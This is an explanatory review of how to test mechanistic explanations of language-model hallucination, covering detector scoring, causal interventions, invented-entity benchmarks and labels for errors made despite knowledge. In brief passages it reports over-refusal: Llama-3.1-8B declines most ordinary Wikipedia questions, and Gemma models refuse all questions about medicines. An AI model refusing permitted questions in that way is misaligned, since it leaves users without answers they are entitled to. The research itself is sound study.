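# Evaluating mechanistic explanations of hallucination in language models

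## What a mechanistic explanation of hallucination claims

Large language models, which are programs that continue text, sometimes hallucinate. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines hallucination as output that reads well but is factually inaccurate or lacks support in external evidence. Examples include naming Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia and adding to a summary a figure that isn't in the original document. Fabrication is a narrower term for supplying details about something that doesn't exist or that the model has no information about.

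Mechanistic interpretability researchers explain a model's behaviour by finding the parts of the network responsible for it and working out what they compute. They have attributed hallucination to features that indicate a name is familiar, failed steps in recalling a fact, and "H-neurons", a small set of neurons whose activity predicts false answers. Before testing such an explanation, we need to establish exactly what it claims, which requires some vocabulary.

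### How a transformer answers a factual question

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes part by part. Given the prompt "Albert Einstein was born in the month of", the model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a long list of numbers for each one. Those lists then pass through a stack of layers.

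Each layer has attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, followed by feed-forward neurons, which work on one position at a time. A head working at the last token, "of", gives a weight to every token up to that point and adds information from the heavily weighted ones to the numbers at its own position. Information about "Einstein" can therefore reach the position where the model has to produce a month. A feed-forward neuron then compares the numbers at a position with a pattern acquired in training, and a good match gives it a high activation. The neuron multiplies its own fixed list of numbers by this activation and adds the result to that position. Some researchers interpret the feed-forward neurons as a memory, with the patterns as keys and the fixed lists as stored values.

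Heads and neurons never overwrite anything. They add to a running sum, the residual stream, which *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes for layer l as

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

where h is the list of numbers at one position, a is what the attention heads add and f is what the neurons add. After the last layer the model multiplies the final sum by one more matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function with the name softmax turns the scores into probabilities. "March" should come out near the top. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

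Because the parts only add, the score for "March" is the sum of contributions from each head, each layer's neurons, and the original token, so it makes sense to ask which of them raised the score. These are only the direct contributions. An early head can also affect the score indirectly by changing the input to later neurons.

The softmax always returns probabilities. If the prompt names an obscure dentist instead of Einstein, it still assigns a probability to each of the twelve months, and "I don't know" is another string of tokens that has to outscore them.

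### Probes, features and interventions

Activations are the numbers the network computes along the way, including the running sum. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label, such as "this answer is false", from activations. A feature is a direction in the activations that responds to a recognisable property of the text, such as the presence of a person's name.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of many features, few of them active at once, and then tries to rebuild the original activations from that combination. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, give the quantity that its training minimises:

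average of ‖a − ψ(φ(a))‖² + λ‖φ(a)‖₁

Here a stands for the activations, φ(a) for the feature values and ψ for the step that rebuilds a from them. The first term penalises poor rebuilding, the second penalises heavy use of features, and λ sets the balance. Neither term measures what a feature means. Joshi and colleagues point out that many different sets of features can do about equally well on this formula, and they cite work in which automatic scores for feature labels were high even on random structure. So a feature labelled "unknown person" still needs evidence that the label fits.

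Everything described so far is observation. In an intervention, researchers change activations during a run to see whether the output changes. They might set a neuron to zero, replace its value with the one from a run on another prompt, or shift the running sum in a chosen direction.

### Scoring a detector

A probe, a feature or a single neuron can serve as a detector of false answers. The usual score for a detector is AUROC, the chance that it scores a random false answer above a random correct one. Five answers are enough to compute it by hand:

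| Answer | Status | Detector's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | false | 0.9 |
| B | correct | 0.7 |
| C | false | 0.4 |
| D | correct | 0.3 |
| E | correct | 0.1 |

Pairing each false answer (A and C) with each correct one (B, D and E) gives six pairs. A scores higher than all three correct answers, and C scores higher than D and E but lower than B. The false answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A tie would count as half a pair. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.0.

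AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't be used to choose a detection threshold or to work out how many alarms will be false when hallucinations are rare. In a small sample, a change in one score can also shift it considerably. If C had scored 0.2, the AUROC would have been 0.67.

### The explanation from training and scoring

The best-known explanation of hallucination is that models guess because training and scoring reward guessing. It does not involve attention heads or neurons. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) presents this explanation and gives an example in which the model DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

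The training part is a theorem. Pretraining fits a model to the statistics of a large body of text, and Kalai and colleagues compare producing valid statements with the humbler task of sorting them, where half of the test items are valid and half are random errors. Any language model can do the sorting: it accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. With V for the number of valid statements, they prove that

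rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × (rate of sorting errors) − V/E − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output that exceeds the threshold and the share of real text that does. Ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero.

A single birthday shows how the bound works. Suppose the date never came up in training, the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 days, and "I don't know" is not an option. No date gets more than 1/364, so the sorter rejects every date, including the true one, and misclassifies half of its test examples. δ is zero, so the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364 in 365. Kalai and colleagues also derive a rule of thumb for arbitrary facts. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

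Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but most benchmarks favor guessing. They give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal, so even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini had slightly lower accuracy, at 22%, but it got 26% wrong and declined 52%.

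In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala, one of the paper's co-authors, called the work "entirely theoretical". A later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds an experiment in which four frontier models answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, while its rate of wrong answers, inferred from the penalised scores, fell from about 28% to about 9%. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would count this as a decline. So the incentive to guess is real, though the experiment doesn't measure how much of any model's hallucination comes from it.

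Other accounts are similarly general. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists a proof that no language model can be right on every input and the finding that human raters, whose judgments steer later training, prefer replies that agree with them.

### Why both kinds of explanation can be true

The statistical account predicts how often errors will occur and on which kinds of fact. It isn't meant to explain how one particular network, given one particular prompt, arrived at 15 June. Kalai and colleagues state that their analysis doesn't rely on transformers or next-word prediction, and they allow that a specific architecture can add errors of its own. Whatever pressure towards guessing there was in training, some arrangement of attention heads and neurons now produces the guesses, and interpretability researchers are looking for that arrangement.

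Explaining some errors requires adding an account of the network's internals to the statistical one. Books and articles are mentioned repeatedly, so the one-off rule predicts few invented references, yet models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that poor internal representations could be the cause. Errors with parentheses are a similar case. Parentheses follow a regular pattern, and OpenAI expects errors on such patterns to disappear as models grow, but some models still make them. *Failure by Interference* (2025) attributes these errors to faulty mechanisms that overshadow sound ones in the same model.

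The statistics do put one limit on what an internal explanation can achieve. A model can't have stored a birthday that never appeared in its training data. Switching off an internal component may make the model output "I don't know" instead of an invented date, but it can't produce the right date except by luck. Researchers who report fewer hallucinations after an intervention should also report what the model output instead.

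### Four claims

Researchers who explain hallucination by internal parts often make four claims in one breath:

1. A signal in the activations predicts false answers.
2. The signal causes them.
3. It sits in these particular parts of the network.
4. All of this holds across kinds of question and across models.

Joshi and colleagues illustrate how easily these are confused. They reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half can be read as claiming more than the evidence supports. That figure is imprecise because it depends on how one reads verbs like "encodes", and they blame the field's unsettled vocabulary more than its results. Their example is refusal, a reply that declines to do what the user asked. If activations at some layer predict refusals, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable there. If changing those activations changes how often the model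 refuses, the researcher can also claim a causal effect under the conditions tested, but neither result shows that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism.

Prediction is the easiest of the four claims to test. The signal must achieve an AUROC clearly above 0.5 on labelled answers that weren't used to choose it, and an AUROC near 0.5 on those answers refutes the claim. Passing this test reveals little about how the model works, because the signal may track something that merely accompanies false answers.

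Showing that a signal causes hallucination requires intervening on it. Turning the signal down should make false answers rarer, turning it up should make them more common, and a random change of the same size should do neither. If the error rate doesn't change, the causal claim is seriously weakened, though perhaps not refuted, because networks sometimes have a second pathway that can do the same job. Positive results can also mislead, because a strong push along some direction may produce false answers through a mechanism the model never uses on its own. Joshi and colleagues raise this risk about steering in general. Turning the signal down in runs where the model hallucinated without any push is more informative.

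Claims about where in a model hallucination arises need to be tested by comparing components. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the residual stream as the only channel between components, so a probe at layer 20 can pick up a signal that layer 5 wrote. An intervention at layer 20 may likewise work by changing a signal that was only passing through. The evidence would be better if silencing the named components removed the false answers while silencing the same number of others did not, and if copying only the named components' activity from a run that hallucinated into a correct run reproduced the error. Finding a second, non-overlapping set of components with the same effects would refute the claim that the first set is the mechanism.

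To test an explanation's scope, a researcher keeps it fixed (same neurons, same threshold, same size of edit) and tries it on new kinds of question. If it does no better than chance on them, the general claim is false, though the local one may still be true. Joshi and colleagues list precedents, including probes that fail when the data shift and edits to a model's stored facts that revert when someone paraphrases the question. Testing the explanation on other models is harder, because neuron 4,000 in one model doesn't correspond to neuron 4,000 in another. The method for finding the part, or the part's function, has to carry over instead.

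### An invented example: neuron N

Suppose someone claims that "neuron N makes the model invent birthdays" because, across 1,000 questions about people's birthdays, N was more active before wrong dates than before right ones. Suppose also that N's activity predicts wrong dates for 300 new people with an AUROC of 0.85. This shows that N's activity predicts errors about birthdays, but not that it causes them. The results would be the same if N responded to rare names, since the model tends to get the birthdays of people with rare names wrong.

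To test the causal claim, the researcher sets N to zero and asks again. If 15 June changes to 2 March, N influenced which date the model gave but not whether it invented one. If the model now answers "I don't know" for obscure people and still gets Einstein right, the result supports the causal claim. If it also answers "I don't know" for Einstein, N makes the model answer questions in general, and the invented birthdays were a by-product. If the correct date appears, the model had already stored it and N was blocking it, which is a different explanation from the one being tested.

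Attributing hallucination to neuron N is a claim about location. The researcher can test it by silencing other neurons in the same layer, one at a time. If silencing any of thirty others lowers the rate of invented dates as much as silencing N does, N has no distinctive role. It may also be that an attention head several layers earlier detects the unfamiliar name and N only relays the signal. Silencing that head while holding N at its usual value would help test this. If the model stops inventing dates even then, the head acts through other routes, and N is at most one of several.

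As worded, the claim covers only birthdays in one model. For a paper titled "The hallucination neuron", N would need to have the same effect on death dates and dissertation titles, and the same search would need to find a working counterpart in a second model. Even the narrower claim could fail if N's effect disappeared when the question was "When was she born?" instead of one asking for a day and a month.

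## Choosing which kind of false content to study

The claim about neuron N covered only birthdays, and other explanations of hallucination also apply to only some kinds of false content. Which explanations an experiment can test therefore depends on the questions put to the model. If a model names a manufacturer for a medicine that doesn't exist, the cause can't be a failure to recall the real manufacturer, because there isn't one. If it gives the wrong father for the violinist Yehudi Menuhin, the cause could be failed recall, but is unlikely to be a failure to notice an unfamiliar name.

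### Six kinds of false content

**Invented entities** give the least ambiguous labels. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as "Who manufactures the medicine volor pri octacap?" The medicine doesn't exist, so any company a model names is a fabrication, and researchers can label the answer without knowing what was in the training data. These questions can test explanations of why a model answers instead of refusing, including those based on whether a name is familiar. Because there is no fact to recall, they can't test explanations of how recall fails.

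**Real but obscure entities** require a reference work to check answers against. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, had a language model write 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia pages, including one about how a survey of critics ranked the 2019 film *Honeyland*. They sorted the pages into ten levels of difficulty by how central each page is in a network of links. The labels depend on automatically written reference answers, 97.2% of which were correct in a sample they checked. It's harder to establish whether a fact was in the tested model's training data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes the assumption that Wikipedia was in the training data as an approximation.

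Errors about obscure entities are suited to testing explanations in which a model's familiarity with an entity is a matter of degree. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) estimates an entity's popularity from page views, links and similar statistics, and separates responses that describe the wrong thing altogether from responses that get single facts wrong. The first kind of error suggests that the model didn't recognise the entity, and the second that it failed to recall an attribute. The automatic checks agreed with human judges 79% of the time on the first kind and 88% on the second, so the separation is approximate.

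**Wrong attributes of well-known entities** are a natural choice for studying failed recall. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that named "Salomon Menuhin" as Yehudi Menuhin's father. Researchers take such questions from databases of facts and compare the model's answer with the stored one. But a mismatch isn't always an error, because people can have two occupations and companies change their CEOs. On a sample of 120 answers chosen to include ambiguous cases like these, human annotators agreed with the automatic judge 83% of the time. For invented entities, they agreed on all 200 answers checked. Researchers also have to determine separately whether the model lacked the correct fact or erred despite knowing it.

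**False premises** combine familiar things in a relation that doesn't hold. *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses FalseQA, which pairs, for example, a question about why human blood is colorless with one about why it is red. Responses are labeled by whether they challenge the premise, but a response can do this only partly, by correcting the user and then answering anyway. Familiarity of names explains little here because blood and colors are both familiar. A tendency to go along with the user could explain why a model accepts a false premise, and Gao and colleagues used FalseQA to argue that their H-neurons underlie this tendency.

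**Contradiction of a supplied document** is judged against the document rather than the world. In an example from Bang and colleagues, a document states that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Cape Town. A model that answers "Paris" when asked what the document says has hallucinated, even though Paris did host the 2024 Games. Researchers disagree about which behaviour is the fault. FaithEval, a set of about 4,900 questions with documents, includes documents that contradict common knowledge. Bang and colleagues treat following such a document as correct. Gao and colleagues use the same accuracy figure to measure over-compliance, so for them lower is better. A component that makes a model follow documents would therefore appear to reduce hallucination in the first study but cause it in the second.

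Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, avoid part of the difficulty by starting from 100 questions that all the frontier models they tested could answer from a document. They then damage the question or the document, for example by adding a second revenue figure that conflicts with the first, removing the CEO's name, or asking about a "Mars division" that the company doesn't have. Because the models could answer the original, the damage is the likely cause of any new error. Language models wrote the changes and checked each other's work, but some pairs of checkers agreed barely more often than chance, so Muhamed and colleagues kept only changes that every checker approved. A human expert then approved 93% of a sample from the single-document set. Questions with documents can test explanations based on attention, since attention heads have to carry the answer from the document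 to the end of the prompt. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) tests one such explanation separately on documents and on invented entities.

**Invented sources** are the sixth kind. A model asked for papers on a narrow medical topic may list one that nobody wrote. Gao and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-3.5 hallucinated in about 40% of citation tests and GPT-4 in 28.6%, though both models are now old. Someone has to look up every reference, and needs a rule for a real author attached to a title that doesn't exist. Explanations based on familiar names have trouble accounting for these errors, because the non-existent paper first appears in the model's own output rather than in the question. Such an explanation would need evidence that the network also registers unfamiliarity in names it has just produced.

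### How researchers make up names

Much of the mechanistic work relies on invented entities, so the quality of the names matters. Liu and colleagues built UnknownBench, which consists of FalseQA and two sets of questions with invented words. For one set, they put names from an online fantasy-name generator into 10 to 15 question templates for each of six categories (animals, food, countries, medicines, sports and general nouns). The resulting 2,078 questions include "What is the capital city of Eprurg?" Vicuna-13B's answer to a question about the predators of the "Ruksoup" was that humans hunt it for its meat. For the other set, they replaced a noun in a real question with an invented word, so that "What is the orange stuff on my sushi?" became a question about "my Wazzasoft".

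Each part of UnknownBench has a control group of answerable questions. A refusal rate means little without one. The 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama-2 refused 7.4% of the unanswerable questions and 7.1% of the answerable ones, so its refusals had almost nothing to do with whether an answer existed. The 2023 version of GPT-4 refused 65% of the unanswerable questions and 12% of the answerable ones. More recently, *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) used UnknownBench to check whether a model refuses more appropriately after training on facts it can already recall.

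HalluLens also has three parts: the short Wikipedia questions, 250 prompts that call for longer answers, and a set of prompts about things that don't exist. For non-existent species and medicines, Bang and colleagues recombined words from real names to produce names like "Penapis lusitanica", then checked the results against a database of over 145,000 taxonomic records and a list of 250,000 medicines. For businesses, events and products, they had language models brainstorm names and then searched the web for each one. Models can often identify names they invented as fictional, so Bang and colleagues rotated the work among three models, with two proposing names and the third combining them.

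The score is the share of invented entities that a model describes as if they existed. GPT-4o did this for 42% of them and Llama-3.1-8B for 13%. However, Llama-3.1-8B also refused 83% of the ordinary Wikipedia questions, compared with 4% for GPT-4o. Its low score therefore comes at least as much from refusing questions in general as from any ability to spot fakes.

One problem with an invented name is that it may already belong to someone. Lu and colleagues assembled 3,000 questions about made-up subjects and looked up each subject in Wikipedia and the database Wikidata, flagging exact and near-exact matches. Only five were suspect, all of them superheroes, such as "Captain Lake". But another question asks for the father of "Emily Brown", and there must be many people with that name. The check rules out famous ones, but the training data could still mention a lesser-known Emily Brown and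 her father. Lu and colleagues accept that their names are only likely to be unknown.

The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, may also split an invented name in an unusual way. It's likely to keep a common surname whole but split "Eprurg" into several fragments. A neuron that responds to unusual sequences of fragments would then predict fabrication without tracking the model's knowledge. Recombining real words reduces this risk, but the parts may be familiar to the model. All 13 models that Bang and colleagues tested accepted recombined names more often than brainstormed ones, with rates of 66% and 19% for GPT-4o. Familiar parts could be the reason, but the recombined names were species and medicines while the brainstormed ones were businesses, events and products, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity. Real, rare names that split into a similar number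 of tokens would make a better control.

Finally, a strange name can reveal that a question is a test. "Volor pri octacap" looks more like filler text than a trade name, and a model may have learned in training to decline questions that look like tricks. In Gao and colleagues' tests on Mistral-7B, a classifier that used randomly chosen neurons correctly classified 81% of answers to invented-entity questions, compared with 62% for ordinary trivia. Since random neurons did that well, the classifier may have been detecting something crude, such as the oddness of the text, or benefiting from a lopsided mix of answers. Medicines pose another problem, because Bang and colleagues found that Google's Gemma models refused to discuss them whether or not they existed. An experimenter who asked only about invented medicines would have wrongly concluded that Gemma was very good at recognizing what it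 didn't know.

### When the name stays unknown and the question changes

Lu and colleagues asked only about subjects the model shouldn't know, and varied the relation they asked about, such as "is in the country of". For some relations, one fixed formula takes the model's internal representation of any subject, such as a landmark, close to that of the right object, the country. They hypothesized that this makes it easy for the model to produce a plausible object for any subject, including one that doesn't exist. Where no such formula fits, a plausible object should be harder to produce, and the model should be more likely to refuse.

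To measure how well a formula fits a relation, they used real facts. They took the activations for the subject's name at a middle layer (s) and for the object's name at a late layer (o), averaging over tokens. On 75% of the pairs they fitted a matrix W and a constant b that predict the second from the first:

ô = W s + b

Each relation had fewer pairs than the formula had inputs, so many choices of W would have fitted perfectly. They used ridge regression, a standard method that penalises large entries in W, and scored the result only on the remaining pairs:

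Δcos = average of [cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o)]

The cosine of two lists of numbers is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If a landmark's activations have a cosine of 0.1 with those of its country, and the formula's prediction has a cosine of 0.8 with them, the improvement is 0.7. A relation counts as linear if its average improvement is high. In the examples Lu and colleagues give, the relation between a landmark and its country scores 0.94, and the one between a company and its CEO scores 0.62.

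The SyntHal benchmark covers 15 relations with 200 made-up subjects each. The subjects' names combine parts from a fixed list, so they look like ordinary names rather than random strings. One model answered the United States when asked for the country of "Tedoso Hall", and a model asked for the CEO of "Dalete Systems" gave the name "Golan Vekstein".

A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each response as a refusal or a hallucination. Any specific guess counted as a hallucination, even if it was hedged, like "I am not sure, but his name might be John", or happened to be correct. This rule explains why human annotators could agree with every label they checked. But it gives a hedged guess and a confident invention the same label, so SyntHal measures whether a model will name something, not whether it will assert it. The instruction to "answer with a single short phrase" left the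 models little room to hedge anyway.

The hallucination rate rose with linearity in all four models. The correlation r in the table is 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship across the 15 relations and 0 for none. The last two columns give the hallucination rate after a change to the instruction.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Correlation with Δcos | Rate with no instruction | Rate when told to admit ignorance |
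|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 63.5% | 0.66 | 37.8% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 0.58 | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.0% | 0.84 | 26.7% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.1% | 0.60 | 27.2% | 0% |

Linearity accounts for between about a third and 70% of the variation among relations, based on the squared correlations. Fifteen relations is a small sample, and for Gemma the 95% interval runs from 0.19 to 0.95. Still, the correlation stayed positive in every model when Lu and colleagues left out any one relation. It also appeared in Mistral models with 24 billion parameters (0.90) and 123 billion (0.58). Without the short-phrase instruction, it held in three of the four models, and Llama hallucinated too rarely to test it. When the instruction told models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know, almost all the hallucinations disappeared, leaving no pattern to measure.

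For real subjects, they also collected 13,960 answers that didn't match the database. Of these, 81% were at least the right sort of thing, such as a real country when the question asked for a country. This share was higher for more linear relations, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.82. Among questions the models answered, accuracy was also higher for linear relations. The same structure may therefore help a model give correct answers about facts it has learned, but also contribute to wrong answers about facts it hasn't.

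I think the most serious rival explanation is the number of possible answers. There are seven continents but an enormous number of possible CEOs. A small set of answers could make a relation easy to fit with a formula. Separately, it could encourage guessing, because a guess among seven is right far more often, and the training incentives that Kalai and colleagues describe would favor guessing in such cases. Lu and colleagues tried six ways of controlling for the spread of answers in the real data. Linearity remained a significant predictor in five. In the sixth, which controlled only for the effective number of answers, the result fell short of significance (p = 0.09). They also could not measure how often each relation appears in the models' training data.

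The evidence for the proposed mechanism is only correlational, as the researchers acknowledge. They fitted the formula to real subjects and never tested whether it predicts the particular answers models give for invented ones. The evidence would be much stronger if disrupting the linear structure during a run made the models refuse more often.

### What this means for explanations based on names

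*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) traces much of hallucination to entity recognition. It reports features that indicate whether a model recognises a name. Steering activations along these features made a model refuse questions about known entities or invent attributes for unknown ones. In the simplest version of this account, an unfamiliar name triggers a refusal, and the model fabricates an answer when that trigger fails.

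That version doesn't predict Lu and colleagues' result. If only the name mattered, a model should refuse about as often when the question is about an unknown person's father as when it is about the person's sport, but the refusal rate varied with the relation. The kind of name could still explain this variation, because SyntHal changes it along with the relation. Questions about constellations use invented stars, and questions about parents use invented people. Lu and colleagues had a language model rate how real, fictional or nonsensical each name looked. Controlling for these ratings one at a time left a correlation of 0.67 to 0.70 across the four models, which makes this explanation less plausible. Using the same invented people in all seven of the benchmark's questions about persons, and reporting the refusal rate for each question, would nearly rule it out.

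Recognition could still be part of the explanation. An unfamiliar name might raise the score of "I don't know" by a fixed amount, while the relation determines the score of a candidate answer such as "United States". The model would then fabricate when the candidate scored higher. This would also explain the large effect of the instruction to admit ignorance, which could raise the score of refusing for every relation. However, Lu and colleagues tried that instruction only on invented subjects, so it may have made the models more likely to refuse any question.

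Researchers could use the recognition features to test a prediction of the two-part account. They would ask about several relations for one invented name and record how active the "unknown" feature is each time. If its activity stays the same while the refusal rate changes, something other than recognition also affects refusal. If its activity changes with the relation, the feature doesn't depend only on the name. A transformer processes text from left to right, so in "What country is Tedoso Hall in?" the word "country" can influence the activations at the name. Putting the name first in every question would prevent that.

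### Is every wrong answer a hallucination?

Researchers testing whether an explanation is general need false content from many fields, and may be inclined to use whatever benchmarks exist. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested H-neurons in six domains, including financial sentiment, everyday moral judgment and the detection of security flaws in code. They labelled an answer as a hallucination if it didn't match the benchmark's answer.

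In the sentiment task, the model reads a sentence from financial news and classifies it as positive, negative or neutral. Everything it needs is in the prompt. If it replies "neutral" where the annotators chose "positive", it hasn't invented a fact or failed to recall one, and another annotator might have agreed with it. A definition broad enough to call that reply a hallucination, on the grounds that the supplied text doesn't support it, would also cover every other misreading. The moral judgments are even further from hallucination, since the reference answer is a view about right and wrong. When the model misses a security flaw, it at least makes a false statement about something checkable, though the likely cause is poor reasoning about the program.

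Bang and colleagues define hallucination more narrowly than most, as output that conflicts with the training data or the prompt. By this definition, a model trained before the Paris Games that names Tokyo as the latest Olympic host is out of date but not hallucinating. They also don't accept TruthfulQA, a popular test built around common misconceptions, as a hallucination benchmark, because the model may be repeating a falsehood it learned from its training data. The definition seems too narrow for someone who only cares whether the output is true, but it is useful for mechanistic work because repeating a learned error and making something up could easily involve different parts of the network. It is hard to apply when outsiders can't inspect the training data.

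A wrong sentiment label is better described as a classification error. If a detector built on trivia questions fails on sentiment, it may be narrow, or it may be correctly not flagging a different kind of mistake, and we can't determine which from this experiment. A fairer test of generality would keep the kind of falsehood fixed and change the subject area, for instance by asking about invented medicines, court cases and companies, with real ones as controls.

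## Sorting questions by what the model knows

When researchers asked Gemma-2-9B for the longest-serving captain in Manchester United's history, it answered "Roy Keane" instead of Bryan Robson under both prompts they tried. When they asked who Solomon's mother was in the Old Testament, it answered "Bathsheba" under a plain prompt but "Mary" after a prompt containing wrong answers to other questions. An ordinary benchmark would score "Roy Keane" and "Mary" the same way, as false. But a failure to recall a stored fact could explain "Mary", while it can't explain "Roy Keane" if the model never stored Robson's name.

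A false answer like "Roy Keane" is called an error from ignorance (HK− in some papers), and one like "Mary" is called an error despite knowledge (HK+). Researchers have to assign these labels separately for each model. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024), the source of both examples, compared what three models knew. In pairwise comparisons, both models reliably answered about 80% of the trivia questions that at least one reliably answered. Their errors despite knowledge overlapped much less. Of the questions that both models knew and at least one then got wrong, both got only 10% to 36% wrong.

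### The WACK procedure

Simhi and colleagues named their method WACK, for "Wrong Answers despite having Correct Knowledge". They took 30,000 questions from each of two general-knowledge sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and kept to answers of at most five tokens. They ran the method on Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B:

1. The prompt gives three questions with correct answers, followed by the test question.
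2. The model answers six times, with a limit of five tokens. One answer is greedy, which means that the model always picks the most probable token. The other five are random samples at temperature 0.5, a setting that favors probable tokens but sometimes lets others through.
3. A program searches each output for the exact reference answer. If all six contain it, the model counts as knowing the answer. If none do, the question goes into the ignorance class. The researchers set aside everything in between.
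4. The model gets each known question again under an altered prompt and gives one greedy answer. If the reference answer is missing, this is an error despite knowledge.

For Llama on TriviaQA, this produced 15,829 known questions (66%), 7,356 in the ignorance class (31%) and 816 in between (3%). On Natural Questions, 64% of questions were in the ignorance class.

The table lists the four altered prompts and the percentage of known questions that the models got wrong with each. The ranges cover the three models.

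| Prompt | What it adds | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | An instruction to be accurate | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| Persona | A request in the voice of, say, a nervous grandmother | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| Alice-Bob | A story, with typos, about a weak student who only needs to pass a test | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |
| Snowballing | Three other questions with false answers | 10.6–18.3% | 15.7–23.5% |

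The models gave wrong answers to between 4% and 24% of the questions they knew. Even when the only text added to the prompt was an instruction to be accurate, they got 4% to 12% wrong. But the three milder prompts also gave one solved example instead of three. Losing two examples may have caused some of the errors, which would help explain why such different texts produced such similar error rates. Testing the plain prompt with one example would show how many errors came from losing the other two.

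### Whether the labels predict anything

If the labels mark a real difference, the two kinds of error should respond differently to the same treatment. Simhi and colleagues tested this on 500 errors of each kind by adding an instruction to be "entirely factual and precise, regardless of any issues in the text" before each prompt. The instruction corrected 9% to 51% of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer, depending on the model and prompt, but only 0.8% to 3.2% of the errors they made because they did not know it.

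Part of this gap follows from the definitions. An error despite knowledge is one that the model avoids under another prompt, so almost any rewording might correct some of these errors. The corrective instruction also closely resembles the "truthful" prompt under which some of the errors first appeared. An irrelevant sentence of the same length would have been a useful control.

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much the same group, tried to check the labels without relying on prompts. The researchers shifted the activations of 48 attention heads from their average on false answers towards their average on correct ones. They reasoned that this adds no facts, so it should help only where the model has already stored the answer. On TriviaQA, the shift corrected about 13% to 21% of errors made despite knowledge and 5% to 7% of errors from ignorance. The difference supports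 the labels, but the corrected ignorance errors suggest that the model had stored the answers to some questions in that class, unless those corrections were luck.

The 2024 study also tested whether activations differ between the two kinds of error. It used probes to classify equal numbers of correct answers, errors from ignorance and errors despite knowledge. Guessing would give 33% accuracy. The probes reached about 50% under the three milder prompts and 60% to 70% under snowballing. The activations therefore contain some information about the kind of error, but too little to sort individual answers reliably.

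Probes trained on errors a model made despite knowing the answer were also better at detecting such errors than probes trained on a generic set of correct and invented answers. But the generic set was built without regard to what the model knew, and it used answers supplied to the model instead of the model's own output, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the knowledge labels helped by themselves.

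### Confident errors despite knowledge

One might expect a model that fails to use what it knows to be torn between two answers. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, tested this by measuring how certain models were when they made errors despite knowledge. They used the Alice-Bob prompt and a prompt written like a child asking for help with a school project. They had three measures of certainty:

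- the probability of the answer's first token;
- the gap between that probability and the next most probable token's;
- semantic entropy, for which the model answers repeatedly, another program groups the answers by meaning, and a low value means that the model kept giving the same answer in different words.

To decide what counts as certain, they chose the threshold t that minimised

(false answers with certainty above t) + (correct answers with certainty below t)

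on equal numbers of false and correct answers. With semantic entropy, lower values mean greater certainty. Between 10% and 40% of errors despite knowledge fell on the certain side. For Mistral-7B with the child prompt, the threshold was a probability of 0.5, and about 20% of the errors exceeded it. In the version of Mistral trained to follow instructions, about 20% of errors had a probability of 0.9 or more. Gemma-2-27B was about as certain of its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version. *HACK* repeated the measurements with prompts that human raters judged neutral, and the share was 9% to 43%.

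*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* counts some answers as "certain" even though the model wasn't very certain of them. In one example, Gemma gave its answer a probability of only 0.31. The question asked for the measure of the number of different species in an area, and Gemma changed its answer from "biodiversity" to "species richness", which is the better answer. Simhi and colleagues had removed 10% to 45% of the apparent errors to avoid such mislabelling, but they evidently missed some.

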